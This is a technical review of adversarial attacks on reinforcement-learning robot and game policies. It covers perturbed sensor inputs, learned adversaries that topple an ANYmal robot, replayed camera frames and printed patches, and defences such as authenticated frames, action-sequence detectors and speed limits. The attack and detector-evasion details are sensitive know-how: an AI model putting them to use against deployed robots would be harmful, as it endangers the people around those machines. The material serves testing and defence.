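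The adversary lost reward for every step the robot stayed up, and gained some for making it tilt, shake or strain its joints. When the researchers instead rewarded the adversary only for lowering the controller's reward, it never made the robot fall. It probably learned just to make the robot walk badly, since most of the controller's reward was for matching the commanded speed. An attack that minimises the controller's reward can therefore miss the failures that matter most for safety.

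#### Keeping the attack smooth

Without constraints, the adversary learned to flip its disturbances abruptly between extremes. Real tilt errors drift and seldom change sign so quickly, so a fall caused by such flipping would have been weak evidence that real errors could make the robot fall.

Shi and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They allowed each disturbance to change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so swinging from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. They also subtracted a penalty from the adversary's training objective:

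λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖,

where Wᵢ holds the weights of the adversary's layer i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit in that layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product limits how much the adversary's output can change when its input changes slightly. Because a robot's observations mostly change gradually, the attack then changes gradually as well.

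#### What happened to the robots

The adversary toppled the simulated robot on flat ground while controlling only the commands and the tilt estimate. Shi and colleagues then ran the attack on a real ANYmal, leaving out the forces because they could not reproduce them accurately. The real robot lost its balance with tilt errors of up to 3°, and the test stopped early to prevent damage. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up, as it did in simulation. That does not establish 2° as a safe limit, because an adversary trained for smaller errors might have found a different way to topple it.

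Within the limits, the adversary could not topple the robot with commands alone, tilt errors alone or forces alone, but it succeeded with every combination of two or more. Testing each kind of disturbance separately would not have revealed this weakness.

Shi and colleagues compared the attack with ordinary tests on a simpler controller, the one with 48 inputs. They pushed the simulated robot's body in four standard ways, such as a constant random push or a brief impact, with forces of up to 100 N along each axis. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same range of forces caused one every time. Both results can be true of the same controller, because 1,000 trials without a fall are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers did not report this comparison for the competition controller, which would presumably have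 been harder to topple.

People also struggled to find the weakness. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simpler controller in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Only three succeeded, averaging 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds per fall. An adversary limited to five changes a second took 1.38 seconds.

#### Training on the attack

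Shi and colleagues then trained the competition controller further, with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries trained against the retrained controller failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot. The robot's joint effort and accuracy in following commands barely changed.

The researchers also tested both versions of the controller on a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress. The original quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one stayed up. Nobody was falsifying the robot's tilt estimates in these tests, so they are some of the best evidence that a weakness found by an attack also matters without an attacker. But they were presented as demonstrations, without failure counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

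Fixing one weakness can leave another in place. In another experiment, the researchers trained the simpler controller with random pushes that came only from roughly in front or behind. A first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After training on that attack, the controller resisted leftward pushes much better, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right.

Controllers that are not learned can have the same problem. The same method toppled a simulated robot whose controller plans its movements with a model of the robot's physics.

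The main doubt about the ANYmal result is whether such a sequence of disturbances would occur in normal operation. Each one was realistic in size, but the adversary chose them all together, in response to each of the robot's movements. An operator's commands and a sensor's errors would not normally be coordinated like this. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", which is plausible for tilt errors that grow on bad ground, where walking is hardest. Their experiment does not measure how often such failures would happen.

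### Whether failure under attack predicts ordinary failure

If sensitivity to attacks predicted ordinary failures, policies that lose the most under attack should also tend to lose the most under natural disturbances. The figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a small comparison, using ordinary policies for three simulated robots:

| Robot | Return lost to random noise | Return lost to the strongest attack |
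|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8% | 77% |
| Walker2d | 3% | 80% |
| Humanoid | None (7% higher) | 83% |

The humanoid lost the most under attack and nothing under noise. Its apparent gain under noise may come from a few poor episodes among the 50 run without it. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a policy can be very sensitive to attacks and hardly affected by random noise of the same size.

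Training against perturbations nevertheless raised the humanoid's return when nothing was attacking it, from 5,271 to 6,624 with one version of Zhang and colleagues' method and to 6,401 with another. The other two robots' returns changed much less. Higher return under normal conditions is a different benefit from resistance to natural disturbances, though both might come from a policy that reacts less erratically to small differences.

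#### Brightness, rotation and blur

Random noise is only one kind of natural disturbance. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with changes like those from a badly adjusted camera. She rotated the image by 1.4° to 5°, shifted it by one or two pixels, blurred it or altered its brightness and contrast. None of these changes used the agent's weights, unlike the Carlini–Wagner optimiser, with which she also attacked the agents for comparison.

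The table shows the damage as a share of the gap between the agent's normal score and the lowest possible score, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | Computed attack | Rotation | Shift | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98.2% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| JamesBond | 45.1% | 63.5% | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Pong | 99.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Riverraid | 92.8% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
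| TimePilot | 56.7% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 66.3% |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the computed attack and sometimes more. Most of them also looked more like the original image than the attacked version did, by a measure designed to match human perception. Korkmaz concludes that harmful directions are common and that an attacker doesn't need to search for a special one. But she chose the strength of each change separately for every game, so the results show the effect of a badly chosen rotation or brightness rather than an average one.

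These agents were fragile in both ways, which fits the idea that one kind of fragility predicts the other. But a proper test also needs agents that withstand attacks, so Korkmaz tested agents trained with two methods meant to make them resistant, RADIAL and a version of Zhang and colleagues' method. Over a range of brightness settings, an agent trained this way lost almost its entire score, while an ordinary agent was hardly affected. Changes in contrast, rotation and compression produced similar results over wide ranges.

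The pattern had exceptions. In BankHeist, blurring reduced the ordinary agent's score by 98.3% and the RADIAL agent's by 98.5%, but the score of the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method fell by only 0.3%. In many of the other comparisons at fixed settings, all the agents failed almost completely, so we can't tell from those results which was more robust.

Korkmaz suggests that training an agent to resist computed attacks may make it more sensitive to changes in brightness. Computed attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a change in brightness affects broad areas.

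This does not contradict a certificate's guarantee. An agent that withstands every change of up to ε per pixel also withstands a uniform brightness change of up to ε, which is one of those changes. It can fail only when at least one pixel changes by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of one grey level for Atari, while the brightness changes that ruined the adversarially trained agent's performance went up to 20, apparently also in grey levels. Shifting an image by a single pixel can also exceed the budget, because it can turn a black pixel white at an object's edge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the more general objection that small bounded perturbations leave out many effects of lighting, weather and camera defects.

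Larger comparisons also suggest that a policy robust to one kind of disturbance may not be robust to another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 17 methods for training robust policies and tested them under 273 disturbance settings. On average, the methods did better than standard training, but their performance also fell markedly as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods changes with which part of the system is disturbed, such as the observations or the physics. It recommends stating the conditions tested alongside any claim of robustness.

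A policy's resistance to white-box attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in rain or with a crooked camera. Failure under attack is more concerning if the attack budget matches the sensors' real errors, as in the ANYmal tests.

#### Finding rare failures without tampering

An attack on observations shows that a policy can fail, but not how often it will. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues, 2018) examines both by searching for failures only among ordinary starting conditions, without altering any sensor readings. One of its agents, a simulated humanoid, failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

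The search found failures of the humanoid in about 35 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing, a factor of 3,100. In a simulated driving task, it needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing. Because failures are rare, a search has few examples to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues trained a model on the failures of weaker versions of the agent and used it to pick the starting conditions most likely to make the stronger version fail.

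A search that favours dangerous situations makes failures look too common, but a simple weighting corrects this. Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the search. The failure rate in ordinary use is then the average, over the search's episodes, of

fail(x) · P(x)/Q(x),

where fail(x) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary starts is dangerous, that the agent fails in one of every 110 dangerous starts, and that it never fails otherwise. If the search uses only the dangerous starts, each is 1,000 times as common as in ordinary use, so P/Q is 1/1,000. The estimate is 1/110 × 1/1,000 = 1/110,000, which is the correct rate. In practice, the search must also try some of the apparently safe starts, or it would miss any failures there.

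The same correction is rarely possible for a white-box attack on observations, because nobody knows P for the perturbations it finds. If the errors in an Atari image were independent, the probability of the exact pattern the attack finds would be practically zero. Field measurements like those behind the ANYmal limits show how large an error can get, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often errors occur in a harmful sequence.

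Searching for situations in which an agent fails can also expose weaknesses unrelated to sensor errors. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* studied agents that, on average, navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did. A search for difficult layouts found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Perturbing the agents' observations in ordinary mazes might not have revealed this problem.

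### Why white-box access helps developers most

A policy's developer always has its weights, but attackers often don't. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, argue that white-box methods therefore favour people trying to fix a system over those trying to break it. The developer can also run as many tests as its resources allow, while an outsider with access only through an online service may face a limit on attempts.

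Casper and colleagues tested how much the access is worth in a simulated football game. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, then trained new opponents to beat them. Each opponent controlled the rival team and could not alter what the target saw. The opponents differed only in what they could observe inside the target's network:

- nothing, as in earlier work on adversarial opponents
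- the probability of each action the target might take next, and its estimate of how well it was doing
- the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which summarise how the target represents the game
- all of these together

All three kinds of opponent with inside information did significantly better than the one without it. The two that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the uninformed opponent did after 50 million. They also ended up stronger, which, as with a stronger attack on observations, lowers the upper bound on the target's worst-case performance.

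White-box access can save a developer more work when the attack is on observations, because the developer can calculate the gradient directly. For an Atari agent, one backward pass through the network replaces the 56,448 queries needed to estimate the full gradient without access to the network's internals.

Publishing a policy's weights, as with OpenVLA and π0, gives attackers the same access as the developer. The developer can still test first, but an attacker needs to find only one failure that the developer missed. The football experiment measured only how quickly opponents found weaknesses, not whether developers could repair them. The ANYmal experiments suggest that several rounds of attack and repair may be necessary.

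## Choosing tests and defences for a particular system

Before running any attack, a developer has to decide whose attack it is. For a security test, the attacker should have only the access that somebody could get to this particular machine. A test of brittleness can use every advantage the developer has. The choice settles which inputs the test may alter and which attack to run:

| Attacker | Inputs the test may alter | What the attacker knows | What to run |
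|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor with a printed pattern | The part of the camera image that the pattern covers | A public base model, if there is one | One fixed patch, seen from many angles |
| Intruder on the camera's network | Camera pixels, in whole grey levels | The same, plus recordings of the camera feed | A universal perturbation, replayed frames and a blank image |
| Intruder with administrator rights on the robot's computer | Everything | The weights | Overwritten actions |
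| Developer looking for brittleness | Every input with a known sensor error | The weights | The strongest white-box attack available |

The third row leaves out perturbations because this intruder has simpler ways to sabotage the robot. The main concern in that case is whether anything outside the computer can still stop the robot.

The perturbation budget also depends on the purpose of the test. In a brittleness test, it should match the sensor's measured error, as in the experiments on the ANYmal robot. A network intruder has no reason to keep perturbations small unless software or a person checks the images.

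### Which controls to run

A test of each attack needs at least four conditions, run from the same starting positions: no attack, random noise with the same budget, an attack computed on a surrogate, and a white-box attack. When Fan and colleagues attacked the simulated car in CarCircle, noise alone accounted for about 38 points of the increase in mean safety cost. Using a surrogate to choose the direction added another 58, and using the victim's own gradients added only 4 more. Someone who compared only the white-box attack with no attack might have attributed the whole increase to stolen weights.

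Random noise used as a control has to be as large as the attack. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full ε. Noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε has a typical (root-mean-square) size of only ε/√3, or 0.58ε. Adding +ε or −ε to each input with equal probability gives a fairer comparison, and Fan and colleagues also ran this control.

They also tested whether the attacker's learned safety constraint mattered by shuffling the labels on its training examples, so that the constraint held no information about safety. When the attack used the victim's gradients, the shuffled constraint led to a mean cost of 52.8 on CarCircle, compared with 100.7 for the real one. On DroneRun, a simulated flying task, the shuffled version did less harm (83.9) than plain noise (128.8). A control like this is worth running whenever somebody claims that an attack works because it has learned what is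 dangerous.

### Which outcomes to record

Measuring only return can miss the harm an attack does. In Fan and colleagues' tests on DroneRun, it would have made the most dangerous of the attacks seem the mildest. When they raised the budget from 0.05 to 0.20, the mean return under attack rose from 829 to 964, while the mean safety cost rose from 8.7 to 256.1.

Total safety cost can mislead too, because

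total cost = violations per step × steps completed.

A drone that crashes early has less time to commit violations, so its total cost can fall even as its violation rate rises. On DroneCircle, another flying task, the violation rate rose from 0.092 to 0.264 per step as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Between budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, the mean total cost fell from 54.8 to 43.2. For example, a drone that flew all 300 steps at a rate of 0.092 would collect a cost of 27.6, while one that crashed after 100 steps at a rate of 0.264 would collect 26.4.

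A test report should give the return, the total cost, the violation rate per step, and how often and how soon episodes ended. If the machine has a separate emergency stop, the report should also give how often the stop triggered. The number of runs also matters, because a test with no failures in n runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

### What the 2026 benchmarks assume

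A developer could instead start from an existing benchmark. Two from 2026 both assume a white-box attacker.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a software library and results for six agents trained to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a simulated motorway. The attacker has the policy's gradients and can alter the 8 or 25 numbers that the policy receives at every step. The paper leaves black-box attacks to future work, and its comparison does not include a random-noise attack. The library computes each perturbation from the undefended policy and then applies the defence, so the attack does not account for the defence.

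Even with that advantage, some defences did more damage than the attacks. The benchmark's score is the average return over several budgets divided by the return without an attack, so 1 means no loss. Under a ten-step gradient attack, smoothing, which averages the last three observations, raised one landing agent's score from 0.590 to 0.752. But it lowered a driving agent's score from 1.004 to 0.530, although the attack alone had not harmed that agent. This makes it hard to accept the abstract's description of smoothing as consistently strong. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones lowered another landing agent's score from 0.793 to −2.018. Developers should test every defence without an attack first.

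Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, on 20 simulated tasks. Their attacker knows the weights, the gradients and the agent's internal state. They do include random noise, and they concede that attacking every frame may be unrealistic, so they also tried attacking less often. These are the scores of one agent, R2-Dreamer, on four tasks, where 1 is the maximum. The attack tries to lower the agent's estimate of how well it is doing:

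| Frames altered | Score |
|---|---|
| Every frame, random noise | 0.912 |
| Every frame | 0.442 |
| Every second frame | 0.678 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.890 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.940 |

An attacker who perturbed only every fourth frame did about as much harm as random noise on every frame. But the perturbations came at regular intervals, and an attacker who chose the critical moments might do more harm.

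*ARB4WM* also shows why a test has to let the attacker adapt. JPEG compression and median filtering, which both remove fine detail, restored part of the lost performance, but much less once the attacker accounted for them when computing perturbations. In a transfer test on a single task, perturbations computed on one agent still did considerable damage to the others. However, all four agents had the same training set-up, which an outsider could rarely copy so closely.

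Neither benchmark limits the attacker to inputs an outsider could reach, so a poor score in either is evidence of brittleness but little evidence of who could exploit it.

### What hardening a policy costs

Fan and colleagues attacked six hardened versions of their controllers. Three came from adversarial training, in which the policy practises under attack or noise. The other three came from a regularizer, which is a penalty added during training. In this case the penalty is roughly

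κ · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x + δ) ),

where δ is a harmful perturbation and κ sets the strength. The policy pays whenever a small change in its input changes its choice of action, as in the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The three versions, labelled kl, klmc and klmr, use different perturbations. These are the mean safety costs under attack at ε = 0.10:

| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
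|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against attacks that seek reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against attacks that seek safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularizer kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularizer klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularizer klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

The best regularizer cut the cost on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8, or to 7.5 when the attacker had the victim's gradients. But on DroneRun, regularization roughly halved the return when there was no attack, from 1,137 to 553. The excluded controller had almost no return even without an attack, so measuring its safety under attack would have been meaningless.

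Adversarial training lowered the cost under attack by a quarter to a third on CarCircle but raised it on DroneRun, in one case almost fourfold. It worked well against random noise on CarCircle, where it cut the cost from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, so a developer who tested only with noise would have approved those controllers. Each entry in the table comes from a single trained controller, so chance differences in training may explain some of the gaps.

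A more cautious policy may be a less demanding defence. On CarRun, which penalises speeding, controllers trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They incurred no safety cost at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their gradients. At 0.20, their safety cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. A car that stays well below the speed limit has more room for error, though the algorithm may also have helped in other ways.

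The developer could also add noise or random behaviour to the recordings that the attacker learns from, as Fan and colleagues did. This weakened the attack on DroneCircle in 14 of 15 tests, but it made the attack on DroneRun 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at the smaller budgets. It also made the DroneCircle recordings much less useful to honest users, whose policies, trained to imitate them, earned at most 387 instead of 740.

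#### Whether the trade is worth making

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues argue that adversarial training causes robot controllers to make transient errors, systematic errors, and errors that appear only under certain conditions. A small drop in average accuracy can hide all three. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested newer training methods on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The methods had improved, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

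Whether a loss outweighs a gain depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose hardening costs a percentage points of success in normal use and gains b points under attack. If the robot is under attack for a share p of its time, and a failure under attack is h times as harmful as an ordinary one, hardening pays when

p · h · b > (1 − p) · a.

With a = 5, b = 40 and h = 1, the robot would have to be under attack more than 11% of the time. If failures under attack were 100 times as harmful, for example because they were crashes rather than late deliveries, 0.12% would be almost enough. The decision could reasonably differ between a delivery robot and a surgical robot.

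Adversarial training doesn't always worsen ordinary performance. The retrained ANYmal walked about as well as before, perhaps because it met its adversary in only a small share of its training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) explains why stronger training attacks can backfire. If an attack is so strong that every action leads to the same terrible result, the agent gets no signal about which action is better. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge, and an attack that hides everything while the agent is on the bridge makes the task impossible, however long the agent trains.

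They therefore limit the attack separately in each situation, so that

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

Here Q is the best return the agent can achieve after a given action, calculated separately for the limited attack, the worst attack and no attack, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose two actions are worth 100 and 60 without an attack, and both are worth 0 under the worst one. With α = 0.3, an attack at the limit leaves them worth 30 and 18, so the agent can still learn which to choose. In a small grid world, an agent trained with a standard robust method became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while one trained with the limited version reached the goal. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α also gave better results than fixed attack strengths in deep reinforcement learning.

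Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training also needs a lot of computing power. The protection can also drop sharply as the perturbations grow. Tekgul and colleagues tested a Pong agent that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had hardened against changes of one grey level, or about 0.004. The agent kept its full score of 21 at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.02 it lost at least nine games in ten under every attack. Training with larger budgets led to poor performance.

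### Defences outside the policy

Other defences leave the policy as it is and change the system around it. They differ mainly in which attackers they affect:

| Defence | Intruder on the camera's network | Printed patch | Intruder on the policy's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated camera frames | Blocks altered and replayed frames | No effect | No effect |
| A second, independent sensor | May contradict the false image | May contradict it, if the patch doesn't affect both | No effect if that computer compares them |
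| Detector that watches actions | May raise an alarm, after a delay | The same, if the patch stays in view | No effect if it runs on that computer |
| Separate limit on speed or distance | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, if it has its own hardware |

The camera authenticates each frame by attaching a code that it computes from the image, a counter and a secret key. The robot's computer rejects any frame with a wrong code or an old counter, so it rejects a frame if an intruder has changed even one pixel. This works equally well for a brittle policy and a robust one. It fails against a patch because the camera is recording a real object. It also fails if the intruder gets the key or changes the image after the check.

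A robot with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports 1% of clear paths as blocked, with independent errors. If the robot stops when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but stops on about 2% of clear paths. If it stops only when both detect one, it misses about 2% of obstacles and stops on 0.01% of clear paths. An attacker who controls one sensor can halt the robot at will under the first rule and hide an obstacle under the second. A robot near people usually needs the first rule, so adding a second sensor does more to prevent collisions than delivery delays.

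#### A detector that watches actions

Tekgul and colleagues built a detector, AD³, that ignores the observations. It looks for unusual sequences of actions:

1. In 12 episodes without an attack, it records how often each action follows each other action.
2. In another 24 safe episodes, it measures how far this pattern normally varies, using the KL divergence, and sets a threshold.
3. During use, it compares the current episode with the normal pattern. It raises an alarm if the difference stays above the threshold for most of a set period.

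The detector that Tekgul and colleagues tested caught all five attacks in Pong without a false alarm. In Freeway it made no errors in 12 of 15 tests, but it missed half of the attacked episodes in one of the other three. In Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had collected enough actions, about three in ten of its alarms were false in some tests. Tekgul and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best results for each game and agent, which a developer facing an unknown attack could not do.

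They also combined the alarm with an emergency stop. The Pong agent then lost no games at ε = 0.01 or 0.02, because a suspended game did not count as a loss. This scoring is fair for a robot that can safely stand still, but too generous for a drone, which would still have to land.

The delay is a bigger problem for robots. In Pong, the detector waited 400 steps before its first comparison and then judged periods of 200 steps. At ten decisions a second, that is a 40-second wait and then 20 seconds per judgement, in which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 30 metres. Attackers can also alter fewer observations to avoid the alarm, although Tekgul and colleagues note that this weakens the attack. The detector as tested needs a short list of possible actions, so a robot that chooses any speed within a range would have to sort its speeds into groups first.

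#### Limits on action

A separate limit doesn't need to know why the policy chose a dangerous action. If a robot moves at speed v, its brakes respond after t seconds and it then slows at a rate b, it stops within

vt + v²/2b.

With a delay before braking of t = 0.2 s and a deceleration of b = 1.5 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.05 metres to stop, and one moving at 1 m/s needs 0.53 metres. Capping the speed at 1 m/s about halves the stopping distance, even if an attacker alters the camera input. But the cap prevents only harms that depend on speed, so it won't stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

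### What official documents ask for

The official documents are closer to this system-wide view than to the benchmarks. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide that sets no pass mark. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. Although it states that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, it gives worst-case testing and evaluating defences as the main reasons to study them.

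Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, with measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Developers may also use backup systems and fail-safe plans to make a system robust against faults. The article does not prescribe a white-box test or a perturbation budget, so developers have to justify the attacker they assume.

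UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks, an assessment of the risks to that type, and tests showing that its protections work. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring for attacks after sale. The regulation lists spoofed messages as a threat, and the corresponding protection is that the vehicle checks that messages are authentic and unaltered. Under this regulation, small perturbations to a policy's input would matter only as one possible result of spoofed or altered messages.

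### A hypothetical warehouse robot

The robot in this example is hypothetical, and so are all its test results. It carries bins between shelves at up to 1.5 m/s. Ten times a second, its policy converts a camera image and two wheel speeds into a speed and a turning rate. The developer trained the policy by reinforcement learning, starting from a published vision model. The camera sends unauthenticated frames over the warehouse network, while motor commands travel on a separate cable. A laser safety scanner with its own wiring stops the motors if it detects anything within 1.2 metres, but it scans only a horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor.

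The developer answers the first six questions as follows:

1. **Weights.** An attacker can download the base model but not the final policy. Attacks computed on a public ancestor worked well on some robot models and hardly at all on others, so the developer measures it. A colleague gets the base model and some camera recordings, and builds a surrogate from them.
2. **Write access.** Someone who controls a device on the camera's route can read and replace frames, but cannot reach the wheel speeds. The test changes raw pixels by whole grey levels and then runs the robot's normal image processing.
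3. **Timing.** The policy uses 40 of the 100 ms between decisions. A 1280 × 720 colour frame takes about 22 ms to reach the intruder over a gigabit link and another 22 ms to reach the robot. That leaves 16 ms, while one gradient might take 120 ms on similar hardware. The intruder therefore has to use a universal perturbation.
4. **Motive.** Replaying an old picture of an empty aisle takes no machine learning. A small perturbation would appeal mainly to someone who wants the failures to look like the policy's own mistakes. The developer tests both.
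5. **Partial control.** A visitor could tape a patch to a shelf. The control is an ordinary picture of the same size.
6. **Brittleness.** The developer runs a white-box attack in simulation with a budget of two grey levels, which is about the camera's own noise.

Each condition gets 200 simulated runs:

| Test | Deliveries completed | Runs stopped by the scanner | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 1% | 0 |
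| Random changes of two grey levels | 97% | 1% | 0 |
| Universal perturbation from the surrogate, two grey levels | 91% | 5% | 0 |
| White-box attack at every step, two grey levels | 38% | 49% | 3 |
| Replayed frames | 12% | 83% | 9 |
| Ordinary picture on a shelf | 96% | 2% | 0 |
| Patch from the surrogate | 84% | 11% | 1 |

All the collisions are with loads that stick out above the scanner's plane. With 200 runs, the zeros still allow a collision rate of up to about 1.5%. The developer can now write two claims:

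- Security: In simulation, an intruder on the camera network can stop most deliveries and sometimes cause a collision, most effectively by replaying old frames, which requires no access to the policy's weights.
- Brittleness: With full access to the weights, changes no larger than the camera's own noise cut completed deliveries from 98% to 38%, although random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

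The first defence worth adding is authentication of the camera's frames, because it blocks both replayed frames and the universal perturbation without changing how the robot drives. A second scanner, mounted higher, would detect the overhanging loads, which is useful even if nobody attacks the robot. The patch would still work, but the visitor could only use it to stop some deliveries and would have to leave it on a shelf, where it could be found.

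Retraining is harder to justify on these results alone. The developer should first test the policy with dimmed lights, a smeared lens and a tilted camera. If it also fails under these conditions, a regularizer may be worth some lost speed, and the developer can compare this option with driving more slowly. After the camera upgrade, the security claim is out of date and the network tests need repeating, but the brittleness claim still holds because the policy has not changed.
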